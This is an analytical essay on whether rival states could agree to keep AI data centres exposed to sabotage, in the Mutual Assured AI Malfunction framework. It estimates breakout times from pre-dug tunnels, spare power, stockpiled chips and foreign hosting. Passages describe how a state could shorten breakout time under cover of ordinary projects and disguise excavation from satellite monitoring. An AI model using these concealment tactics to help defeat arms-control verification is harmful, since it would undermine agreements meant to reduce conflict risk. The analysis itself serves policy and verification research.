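# Preparations that shorten the time needed to harden AI compute, and whether an agreement could limit them

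## Agreements to keep AI sites exposed, and how preparations undercut them

The most capable AI systems are developed in very large data centres, which house specialised chips and can draw as much electricity as a city. Most of these buildings stand above ground, and anyone with satellite pictures can find them. A rival state could bomb them, hack them or cut their power. Some strategists think this weakness is useful because it keeps any one state from making an unstoppable bid for dominance through AI, and they want the great powers to agree to preserve it. A *vulnerability agreement* is a negotiated promise by rival states to keep certain AI sites open to attack or sabotage. No such agreement exists today.

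An agreement to keep AI sites exposed would preserve the *exposed posture*, in which large AI sites stay above ground, in known places, without special protection. A state can abandon that posture by *hardening*, or protecting a data centre against physical attack, for example by putting it under rock or thick concrete. It can also abandon it by *dispersal*, or spreading its computing over so many sites that a few strikes cannot disable it. Both are slow, and the agreement is valuable because the delay gives rivals time to notice and respond. But a state can do much of the slow work beforehand without breaking the agreement. For example, it can dig a tunnel or order more transformers than it needs, and offer a good reason each time.

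### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The idea of agreeing not to fortify AI sites comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one state races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals have strong reason to wreck the project before it finishes. The state could lose control of the system, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and perhaps be able to disarm the others.

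Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of sabotage that begins with espionage, followed by covert tampering with training runs and then open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. The highest rungs are missile strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary, and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

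A state could try to protect a data centre from attack by burying it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They add that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is a hard engineering problem, that enlarging it tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult, and that rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They still do not want to rely on cost alone to prevent fortification, because rumours of it could frighten a rival into acting. They therefore recommend "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications", modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

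They do not spell out what would count as a fortification. An unsigned comment defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's critical essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, goes a little further. The commenter suggests that states that valued the standoff might agree to keep their compute centralised even when they no longer had to, and to disclose how much they had and where it was. A state could also enforce part of this alone by threatening to attack any large underground data centre under construction.

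If a hardened AI site takes years to excavate, rivals can spot it and destroy it before it is finished, which is a good reason not to start building. That reason mostly disappears if the excavation already exists and was officially for another purpose, though cost and cooling remain problems.

### Breakout time and warning time

*Breakout time* is the time from a party's decision to stop keeping its AI sites exposed until it has a militarily significant amount of AI compute protected and running. Analysts usually measure compute in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The parties would have to agree on how many H100-equivalents are militarily significant.

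*Warning time* is the time the other side needs to detect a breakout, decide what to do and act. (People often use the phrase for the time a defender has. In this context it is the time a defender needs.) A vulnerability agreement is safe only while

breakout time > warning time = time to detect + time to decide + time to act.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state starting from nothing needs 36 months to get a large cluster running under rock: 18 to dig, 8 to bring in power, and 10 to install cooling and chips. Its rival needs 12 months to respond, including 9 to notice the project and become sure of it, which leaves a margin of 24 months. Now suppose the state digs the chamber and brings in the power in advance, giving reasons unrelated to AI. Breakout time falls to 10 months, which is less than the rival needs, so the agreement is no longer safe even though nobody has violated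 it.

The real position is probably worse than that subtraction suggests. Excavation is about the most visible part of hardening a site, and the rival's estimate of 9 months to detect the work may have relied on seeing the digging. Once the digging is done, there is less left to see, so detection can take longer even as breakout time falls.

A preparation saves time only if it shortens the *critical path*, the chain of steps whose combined length sets the finishing date. Doing the digging and power work early saves 26 months because both are on that path. If the chips had taken three years to arrive from the day of the decision, a finished tunnel would not have saved any time.

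### Hedging, latent preparations and violations

Nuclear weapons researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. *Never Say Never Again* (Levite, 2002) asks why the dozens of nuclear-armed states forecast in the 1960s never appeared. Part of the answer is that some governments chose "nuclear hedging". *Living with nuclear hedging* (Bowen and Moran, 2015) quotes the definition of hedging as a national strategy of "maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a viable option" to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly. A hedging state relies on its own technical capacity and would need between several weeks and a few years to acquire the weapons.

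The words about appearing to maintain an option apply fairly well to AI. A state that only seems able to bury its compute in a few months worries its rival nearly as much as one that actually can. Hendrycks and his co-authors saw this danger in rumours.

Bowen and Moran summarize hedging as "nuclear latency with intent", but an outsider could not tell from equipment alone whether a country has that intent. By April 2015 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, far more than it needed for reactors that Russia was going to fuel anyway, and Bowen and Moran read the surplus as one sign of a hedge. Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months, according to *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), yet there is little public evidence that it plans to.

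Levite and Dalton now sort the cases by time as well as motive. A latent state has built up relevant capabilities without meaning to and is, very roughly, more than two years from a weapon. A hedging state has created the option deliberately and is more than six months away. A threshold state could have a device within three to six months of deciding to build one. They also warn that estimates of breakout time depend heavily on the scenario, and that a state working in secret would presumably take longer than one rushing openly. They judge a ban on threshold status politically, legally and technically infeasible, and would rather put heavier transparency duties on the states that come close. This precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes to ban AI preparations outright, but perhaps not decisive, because a cavern dug to protect AI compute is easier to see than a warhead design.

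For AI sites, *hedging* means keeping an option to break out quickly without having decided to use it. A *latent preparation* is any step that breaks no rule by itself but shortens breakout time. Unlike Levite and Dalton's "latency", the term implies nothing about motive.

An agreement might forbid either party to run AI chips under rock. One party could still dig a cavern two kilometres from a known data centre and keep government archives in it, which would be a latent preparation. If it later replaced the archives with racks of chips and switched them on, it would violate the agreement, but by then its rival might have weeks to respond instead of years.

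Four preparations matter most:

- Tunnels and chambers dug in advance take excavation off the schedule, and their owner can use them in the meantime for storage, transport or mining.
- Spare power, such as a substation much larger than the present load needs, lets a protected site start up without waiting for the grid, and it looks like ordinary planning for growth.
- Stored chips can fill a new site while the machines a rival is watching stay where they are, and any buyer who fears a shortage has a reason to keep some in a warehouse.
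- *Foreign hosting*, which means running a state's AI computing in data centres on another state's territory, puts compute where a rival cannot strike without attacking a third country, and most of the time it is plain commerce.

Foreign hosting fits Levite's definition of hedging poorly, because the hedging state he describes does not depend on others. The strikes on data centres in 2026 gave even operators with no interest in grand strategy a reason to want the protection of tunnels.

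### Doubts about the premise

Limits on preparations are worth negotiating only if mutual exposure makes the rivalry more stable, and some analysts doubt that it does. Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025) responds to several of them.

Some of the doubts concern observation. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that counting chips and data centres is a poor guide to how close a rival is to superintelligence. He points to DeepSeek-R1, the cheap and capable Chinese model that surprised officials in Washington in January 2025. He adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, across many laboratories at once, and that spying can raise tensions. In one of his examples, which would also fit latent preparations, American analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is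 racing ahead, when it is getting ready to launch a national cloud service. Wildeford and Delaney, writing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, note that a state might also hide its data centres or put them underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they deny that MAIM is to blame. They argue that any race to superintelligence would have the same problem, and that MAIM at least comes with proposals for inspection and for verifying where chips are. That seems fair, but the difficulty also depends on what is being monitored. Under a vulnerability agreement, monitors would look for construction work, power lines and chips, which are easier to find than a new algorithm, and this weakens much of Arnold's case. His stockpile example still applies, because the analysts in it saw the chips clearly but were wrong about their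 purpose.

Another dispute is over red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney say that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify a response. Hendrycks has proposed a line at the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. (He calls the gap between permitted use and decisive advantage a "breakout" distance, which differs from breakout time as defined above.) He also finds the scheme circular, because states are supposed to win transparency by threatening sabotage but need that transparency to know when to carry out the threat.

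Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. Deterrence also does not need exact lines. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a recursion does prove too fast to disrupt, better transparency would let states commit to earlier lines with wider margins.

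The two sides disagree less on that last point than they seem to. MIRI's essay ends by recommending lines that are drawn earlier and that outsiders can monitor, and suggests chip manufacture or the concentration of compute in data centres. A rule against burying data centres is similar, because it concerns large physical objects. However, a party could still prepare in small steps by building a cavern, a substation and a warehouse of chips, none of which is a buried data centre.

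It is also unclear whether the threat would deter anyone. Abecassis argues that sabotage delays a project without stopping it, and cites an estimate that even the Stuxnet worm affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation call the threat "unilateral and coercive" and point out that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the attacker also has to fear retaliation, since the 2018 US nuclear posture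 review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a coercive bid for total dominance. They say the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that races regardless, because it makes the riskiest methods less attractive and forces that state to spend heavily on protection. Frontier data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily. If a rival hardens its sites anyway, the others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

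This reply is weakest for latent preparations. A finished bunker full of chips may well confirm hostile intent, but a storage cavern with an oversized grid connection is only weak evidence of it, and by the time the cavern's use becomes clear, most of the expensive work is done.

It is uncertain how credible the threat is, but one critic, Delaney, gives estimates in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, 60% on China then attacking effectively enough to set American AI development back six months, and 60% on the United States backing down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. The estimates are personal judgements, and treating them as independent is, as he says, a simplification. Still, a state that doubts the threat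 has little reason to leave its data centres exposed in order to preserve it.

Some strategists want the opposite policy. Mazarr would have Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while the United States hides, disperses and hardens parts of its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI ecosystem, which it compares to the developments that steadied the Cold War. Delaney's list of policies for people who would rather see America race than submit to MAIM includes hardening data centres early "in case AI development needs to go underground". Delaney's suggestion is fully a hedge, whereas the other two are sincere proposals for avoiding war, but following them would involve some of the same construction.

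### Where the talks stand

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI, but not about where data centres may be built. They held a first AI dialogue in September 2026 while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the Washington summit later that week, the two governments agreed to make the dialogue regular and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, in which they say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits and promise another exchange by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first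 AI crisis* that there was no formal AI agreement.

Trump and Xi also confirmed in Washington that they would meet twice more in 2026, at international summits in China and the United States, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control.

A vulnerability agreement would require far more. Each party would first have to report its sites, capacities and stocks. Without this *declared baseline*, neither side could tell whether a tunnel or a warehouse of chips was new.

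## Calculating breakout time and what each preparation saves

In the previous section's 36-month example, digging, power and installation happened one after another. Real projects overlap these stages, for example by applying for a grid connection before digging is finished, and this changes how much time each preparation saves.

Estimates for AI are scarce. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to lengthen breakout times among its open research questions. The example below therefore uses round, illustrative figures, and a comparison with real projects follows it.

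### Finding the critical path

Engineers have scheduled large projects with the critical-path method since the late 1950s. It works like this:

1. List every step between the decision and the finished result, with the time each one takes.
2. Mark which steps have to wait for others. Steps that do not wait for each other can run in parallel.
3. Add up the durations along every chain of steps from start to finish. The longest chain is the critical path.
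4. Subtract the length of each other chain from the longest. The difference is that chain's slack, meaning the delay it can absorb before it holds up the project.

Take a state that wants to protect AI compute on its own territory. It has to excavate a cavern, bring in power and obtain chips, and it can start all three on the day it decides. Fit-out, which covers cooling, cabling, racks and testing, waits for all of them. So

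home breakout time = longest of (excavation, power, chips) + fit-out.

Suppose excavation takes 24 months, power 30, chips 9 and fit-out 10. The home route then takes 30 + 10 = 40 months. Digging has 6 months of slack and chips have 21. (Engineers could install some of the cooling before the chips arrived, so the formula slightly overstates the total.)

In this calculation, a step takes no time if its preparation is already complete. The table gives the breakout time for every combination of preparations and compares it with an assumed warning time of 9 months.

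| Finished before the decision | Home breakout time (months) | Months saved | Margin over a 9-month warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0 | 31 |
| Tunnels | 40 | 0 | 31 |
| Chips | 40 | 0 | 31 |
| Tunnels and chips | 40 | 0 | 31 |
| Power | 34 | 6 | 25 |
| Power and chips | 34 | 6 | 25 |
| Tunnels and power | 19 | 21 | 10 |
| All three | 10 | 30 | 1 |

Digging the tunnels in advance saves no time on its own, because the state still waits 30 months for power. Securing only the power in advance saves 6 months, because digging then becomes the longest step. Doing both saves 21 months.

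Preparations are hard to assess one at a time because the time each one saves depends on what the state has already finished. An inspector who assessed a tunnel by itself would find that it saved no time and might approve it. If the state then asked to build a large substation, the substation would save 21 months, compared with 6 if there were no tunnel. The inspector therefore has to redo the whole calculation for each request.

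### One limit at home, but a limit on every route

The longest step in a single route determines how long that route takes, so one well-chosen limit may be enough. Suppose an agreement bans only spare power, and the state completes its tunnels and fills a warehouse with chips. It still needs 40 months. It would need 34 months if the agreement banned only tunnels, and 19 if it banned only stored chips. All three exceed the 9-month warning time, but a ban on spare power preserves more than twice as much time as a ban on stored chips.

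On these figures, the parties could permit every tunnel and warehouse without shortening breakout time, as long as the limit on power held. This would avoid many disputes about railways and mines, but the parties would then be relying on the power limit alone. If one party had already built its tunnels and warehouses and then secretly built the substation, its breakout time would fall from 40 months to 10.

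The route abroad works differently because its steps run one after another, so every month of work done in advance saves a full month. If a state needs 12 months to negotiate with a host country, the host needs 24 to build the data centre, and moving in takes 2, the total is 38 months. Having a signed contract already cuts this to 26 months, and also having reserved capacity already running cuts it to 2.

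A state in a hurry would take whichever route was quicker:

breakout time = shortest of (home route, foreign route).

With no preparations, breakout time is therefore 38 months, not 40. With reserved capacity running abroad, it is 2 months, which is 7 fewer than the rival needs. Restricting tunnels or substations at home would not lengthen those 2 months, and strict rules on foreign hosting would still leave a fully prepared home route at 10 months, so each route needs its own limit.

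By the same reasoning, some extra restrictions would not lengthen breakout time. Suppose the parties ban spare power at home and reserved capacity abroad, but allow signed contracts. The home route then takes 40 months and the foreign route 26, so breakout takes 26 months. Also banning tunnels would not change that figure, whereas restricting contracts would raise it to 38.

Two routes are probably too few. Dispersing compute over many small domestic sites would be a third, with its own steps and durations. Negotiators could easily miss others, and the agreement would not limit any route they missed.

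### Checking the figures against real projects

Published build times vary widely, mostly because they are measured between different start and end points. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives a typical build time of 12 to 18 months, a figure from the data firm Sightline Climate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) uses satellite images and permits, and reports that the largest American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a full gigawatt. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) counts from the land purchase and finds that delivery can take more than four years.

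The most useful estimates are for a smaller site. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates how long a 100-megawatt AI data centre takes to reach first operation in ten countries. The estimate for the United States is 24 months, the average of 18 for sites that generate their own power and 30 for sites that wait for a grid connection. The estimates for the United Arab Emirates and Germany are 22 and 42 months. Real projects in the two American categories averaged 13 and 25 months, but the paper added five months to each because grid queues are growing and the sample probably favours unusually fast builders. Its confidence in the figures for other countries is only moderate to low.

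The ten do not include China, a serious gap because Washington would care most about China's breakout time. Older data suggest that Chinese builders can be quick. According to Analysys Mason's *Established and emerging internet giants are driving demand for hyperscale data centres*, shell construction and fit-out in China often took less than six months in 2020, but that was before the AI boom.

**Power.** The 30 months in the worked example match the American estimate for grid-powered sites. That estimate covers the time to first operation, including the building and its fit-out, so adding another 10 months for fit-out counts some of the work twice. The resulting 40 months may be too long for an American site. It may be too short for a British site, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a grid connection alone takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more in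 the rest of the United Kingdom.

**Chips.** Nine months is near the top of the current range of waiting times. New orders for Nvidia's B300 chip take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, and complete GB300 racks take 14 to 26 weeks, according to Taiwanese press reports cited in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). The wait could grow, because Nvidia expects supply to fall short of demand by roughly $100 billion next year (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*). It could also shrink to almost nothing if a government took chips from its existing data centres. In the worked example, neither change would matter until both the tunnels and the power were ready.

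**Excavation.** Intacture, a data centre in a working mine in northern Italy, has two tunnels, each 170 metres long, 12 wide and 7 high, according to Gpi (2026), an Italian technology company. Excavation took eight months and removed about 63,000 tons of rock, the news site Rinnovabili reports. For the caverns of DUNE, an American neutrino experiment, workers spent almost two years removing close to 800,000 tons, according to UChicago News' *The colossal caverns for Fermilab's DUNE experiment have been fully excavated*. That is about thirteen times as much rock in three times as long. Twenty-four months therefore looks reasonable for a large complex, but a modest first cavern could be ready in well under a year.

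**Fit-out** time matters most for a state that has prepared everything else, because it is then the whole of the breakout time. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation at an ordinary site. Projects that start from an unusual shell seem to need longer. Intacture's builders finished digging in 2024 and spent most of 2025 installing and testing the equipment. In Finland, LUMI, a European supercomputing project, began building a data centre inside a former paper mill in January 2026 and hopes to have it ready for production in spring 2027. Ten months is therefore in the middle of the evidence. A fully prepared state would finish comfortably within a 9-month warning time if fit-out took 5 months, but would finish too late if it took 12.

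**The foreign route.** The 24 months for construction are close to the Emirati estimate of 22, which leaves out the war with Iran. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also model wartime delays of six months and a year. The 12 months for negotiation are a guess. The 2 months for moving in may be too long, at least for small amounts of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, customers can rent hundreds or low thousands of chips with practically no lead time, and Google Cloud accepts some reservations only a few hours ahead.

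### Does building underground take three to five times as long?

*Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that an underground data centre would take 3 to 7.5 years to build if a standard one takes 12 to 18 months, and 6 to 10 years if a standard one takes 24 months. The 40 months in the worked example is at the low end of the first range and well below the second, so it matters which range is more accurate.

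Intacture is one example of how much longer it takes to build underground. Its owners founded the project company in September 2023 and had designed, dug, equipped and tested the site by December 2025. That took about 27 months, roughly 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as a standard build. But this ratio understates the extra time for two reasons. First, the mine was already operating, so there was some access to the rock from the start. Second, the site is tiny. The whole investment was a little over €50 million, which would buy not much more than one megawatt of AI computing at Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of servers. A surface building of that size should take less than 12 months, which would make the true ratio higher.

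Tencent's data centre in the mountains of Guizhou isn't really a better match. When it began trial operation in May 2018, TechNode's *Tencent to store its most valuable data in Guizhou* (2018) described a site built into caves and meant for 300,000 servers. But only about a sixth of those servers are inside the tunnels, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023).

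Using a multiplier at all is also a problem, because rock slows the digging, cooling and fit-out, but a buried site waits for the same grid connection and chips as a surface site. Suppose digging takes 24 months, the surface building takes at most 12, and fit-out takes 5 months above ground and 10 below. If power takes 30 months, the digging is finished before the power arrives, so the surface site takes 35 months and the buried one 40, only 14% longer. If power takes 12 months, the surface site takes 17 months and the buried one takes 24 + 10 = 34, twice as long. The ratio reaches three or more only if power comes quickly and the excavation or fit-out is very slow.

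That might well be true of a gigawatt site, where cooling under rock could be the hardest part. Evidence from Italian tunnels and a neutrino experiment can't settle the question. For a site of around 100 megawatts, three to five times looks too high, and a rival that relied on that figure would overestimate by years how much time it had.

### Changing the assumptions

The example has not yet specified how much compute counts as militarily significant. A state may need only its first 100 megawatts under rock. That is enough power for about 77,000 H100 chips, based on figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Chinese chips provide less compute for the same power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 48,000 per 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects 4.2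 million H100-equivalents on 2 gigawatts at a site in Texas that uses newer American hardware, or 210,000 per 100 megawatts.

Performance per watt has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, 100 megawatts will support four times as much computing power in three years, so a fixed threshold in megawatts would permit more computing each year. Even a threshold in H100-equivalents might be too generous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that if AI systems can automate AI research, breakout may be very fast even on limited compute.

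Small blocks of capacity also come online sooner than whole campuses. At that Texas site, the developer promised the first building for late 2026, while Epoch AI expects the whole campus to take until the end of 2028. OpenAI's site at Abilene, also in Texas, had power for its first 147 megawatts after 13 months, or 16 by another count. For a first 100 megawatts, quicker illustrative figures might be 12 months for excavation, 13 for power, 6 for chips and 5 for fit-out. The unprepared home route then takes 18 months. With tunnels and power ready it takes 11, and with chips ready too it takes 5, which is less than the rival's 9. If the agreement bans only one preparation, the state needs 18 months without spare power, 17 without tunnels or 11 without stored chips. All three are longer than the rival's 9 months, so a single limit still works, but a ban on stored chips alone leaves only 2 months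 to spare.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data centre needs another year after first operation to reach its full 100 megawatts. If a rival counts from when the first rack is switched on and a state counts from the last, their estimates for the same project could differ by twelve months.

A state could also rush construction. The company xAI completed its Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, whereas a project of that size typically takes about two years. It used mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. A government that had decided to break out could presumably waive its own permits.

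Speeding up a step saves time only if that step is on the critical path. In the original example, cutting power from 30 months to 24 saves 6 months, but any further cut saves nothing unless the state also digs faster. Speeding up one step can therefore change which limit is best. Suppose on-site generators bring power in 12 months and nothing else changes. A ban on spare power alone now leaves the state needing 22 months, compared with 34 under a ban on tunnels alone. Negotiators who had limited only power because it was the slowest step on paper would have chosen the wrong limit. This risk is a strong reason to limit both.

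Ordinary projects more often run late than early. More than a quarter of the 110 data centre projects due in 2025 slipped, according to Axios. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes satellite evidence of possible delays at sites due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the concern is overdone, because many of the late projects were speculative announcements without equipment on order. Their forecast for the largest cloud companies' sites moved by only about 1% in six months. They also describe a developer that planned to build a 50-megawatt phase in New Jersey in 4 months but took 10 or 11, which was still fast for the industry. A state breaking out would avoid some causes of delay, such as local opposition, but not others, such as late shipments of chillers.

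Uncertainty about how long each step takes makes the estimate less precise. When steps run in parallel, it also makes the route slower, on average, than a calculation from average durations suggests. Suppose digging is equally likely to take 18 or 30 months, and power is equally likely to take 24 or 36, independently of digging. The averages are still 24 and 30 months, but the project always waits for whichever step is slower, so the average wait is 31.5 months, not 30.

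The effect is larger across routes and goes in the opposite direction. If the home route is equally likely to take 28 or 52 months, and the foreign route 26 or 50, their averages are 40 and 38 months. A state that started both and used whichever finished first would break out after 32.5 months on average, and after 26 months half the time.

A state planning its own breakout also has to allow for the slow end of the range, while its rival has to worry about the fast end. The rival may respond too late if it overestimates breakout time, or sabotage a project that was no threat if it underestimates it. A rival planning around the 9-month warning time should therefore check it against the 5-month schedule for a fully prepared first 100 megawatts as well as the 10-month schedule in the table.

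## Tunnels and chambers dug in advance

In the worked example, a finished chamber saves a state up to two years, or no time at all, depending on whether the power and chips are ready. Digging is also harder to reverse than the other preparations. A state can sell spare chips or disconnect a substation, but a cavern remains unless someone fills it in. An agreement would therefore have to deal with chambers dug before the AI industry existed as well as new ones.

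### What the builders still have to install

To turn a bare chamber into a data centre, builders have to bring in high-voltage cables and transformers, keep water out, lay floors, run fibre to the surface, and install pumps, ventilation and fire protection before they can bring in the racks. The worked example allows 10 months for all this.

Cooling is probably the hardest part. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and rock conducts heat too slowly to carry it away. A 100-megawatt site cooled only by air would need about 5,500 cubic metres of it every second if the air warmed by 15°C on its way through. If all the air came in through one tunnel 6 metres wide and 8 metres high, it would have to move at about 115 metres per second, much faster than the wind in a severe hurricane.

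Water carries far more heat than the same volume of air. About 2.4 cubic metres of water per second, warming by 10°C, would remove roughly 100 megawatts. That flow fits through a pipe about a metre across, with a second pipe to carry the warmed water out. The heat must still be released outside the rock, such as into a river or the sea, or through cooling towers. Cooling towers stand in the open, where a rival can find and bomb them, so the rock protects the chips much better than it protects the cooling.

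A wide hall suits a training cluster better than a long, narrow gallery because it keeps the racks closer together. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, note that the copper cables between racks work over about 3 metres, and that the usual optical cables for the first layer of switches reach roughly 50 metres. Longer optical links exist but cost more.

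A state could also do some of the fit-out early without arousing suspicion, because a government archive needs dry floors, lighting, ventilation, fire protection and a fibre connection. An archive has no use for 100 megawatts of power or metre-wide water pipes, so those are the most revealing things an inspector could look for.

### How big underground data centres are

Most existing underground data centres occupy spaces dug for another purpose, according to *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026). Pionen, about 30 metres below Stockholm, was a civil defence bunker from 1943, and its operator is now converting a Second World War bunker in Gothenburg. A site in Boyers, Pennsylvania, was a working limestone mine until the early 1950s. Miller says that going underground is expensive and doesn't suit many customers, though interest rose after the drone strikes on Amazon's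 data centres.

None of the sites with usable figures is close to frontier scale. Intacture, the Italian mine site with a budget for about one megawatt of AI computing, has two tunnels that together have about 4,000 square metres of floor. Tencent's site in Guizhou is bigger, with room for roughly 50,000 servers inside the mountain. Project Natick, Microsoft's experimental undersea data centre, ran 864 servers on 240 kilowatts. At that rate, the Guizhou servers would draw about 14 megawatts, though they may well differ from Natick's. Teague and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 150 to 200 megawatts, which is more than ten times as much.

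Floor space does not explain the gap. If a chamber can hold 2.5 kilowatts of equipment per square metre, counting aisles and pumps, Intacture's floor could take 10 megawatts. At that density, 100 megawatts would need 40,000 square metres, which a large limestone mine can easily provide. Digging a new chamber of that area, 7 metres high, would produce about 620,000 tons of rock at Intacture's ratio of rock to volume. Excavating the main DUNE caverns took almost three years, from spring 2021 to early 2024, and produced close to 800,000 tons. At that pace, 620,000 tons would take a little over two years, so 24 months for a 100-megawatt chamber still looks about right.

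The result depends heavily on how tightly the equipment is packed. Natick's cylinder held about 7 kilowatts per square metre, though nobody had to work inside it. At that density, the same 100 megawatts would need only about 14,000 square metres, which means excavating about 220,000 tons of rock.

The fit-out time is the weaker estimate because it isn't based on any large examples. Engineers know how to dig big caverns, but the sites above give no evidence that anyone has cooled 100 megawatts of chips inside one, and the first attempt could easily take longer than 10 months.

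### Ordinary reasons to dig

Countries dig for many reasons, and the resulting spaces differ a good deal in how useful they would be for computing.

| Ordinary purpose | What would help a data centre | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limestone or salt mine | Very large, level floor with truck access | Heavy power and cooling water |
| Metro | Strong power supply and wide station halls | Free space, because trains and passengers use it |
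| Underground hydropower station | High, wide hall with water and high-voltage lines | Free space while the turbines are there |
| Storage of food or archives | Dry halls, sometimes with climate control | Heavy power and cooling |
| Military or civil shelter | Thick cover, blast doors and filtered air | Large halls and heavy power |

A large pumped-storage hydropower station is the closest match. It pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and lets it flow back down later to generate power, and it draws hundreds of megawatts while pumping. A state could dig the hall, connect the power line and then postpone the turbines, citing its budget. It would then have most of what a protected data centre needs.

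An agreement that covered every tunnel would be unworkable, so its authors would have to name the features that matter:

- enough rock overhead to stop the weapons that the parties have in mind
- a large area of unobstructed floor, counting connected chambers together
- an entrance wide enough for transformers and racks
- a power supply far beyond what lighting, ventilation and the declared use require
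- a way to carry away the same amount of heat.

Many mines have the first three features, and many factories on the surface have the last two. Sites with all five are rare outside hydropower, so a rule that applied only to them would not affect most mines, metros and shelters. Protection is also an ordinary reason to build underground, as in the United Arab Emirates' plan, and these features would not distinguish an operator that fears attack from a government preparing to break out.

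### What outsiders can see

Large excavations are hard to hide while they are under way. Removing 620,000 tons of rock in 25-ton truckloads over two years takes about 34 trips a day. The trucks need a road and the rock needs a dump, and both show up in satellite images. Analysts can estimate the size of the chamber from the volume of the heap, after allowing for the extra space that broken rock takes up. Builders can mislead them by using the rock for concrete, tipping it into an old pit or mixing it with the waste from a real mine.

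A tunnel's entrances are some evidence of its purpose. Their number and width limit what can go in, and thick doors or a bend behind the opening suggest that the owner expects an attack. Satellite radar works at night and through cloud, and by comparing passes, analysts can measure very small movements of the ground. This helps most with shallow digging in soft ground, since a chamber deep in hard rock may hardly disturb the surface. New power lines and cooling equipment come later and are better evidence of computing than the tunnel itself.

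Most of these signs disappear once the digging stops. Teague and colleagues say something similar of undersea cables, which they argue leave nothing distinctive to find if a state lays them before monitoring begins or during normal commercial work. A chamber finished the year before an agreement would be hard to detect for the same reason.

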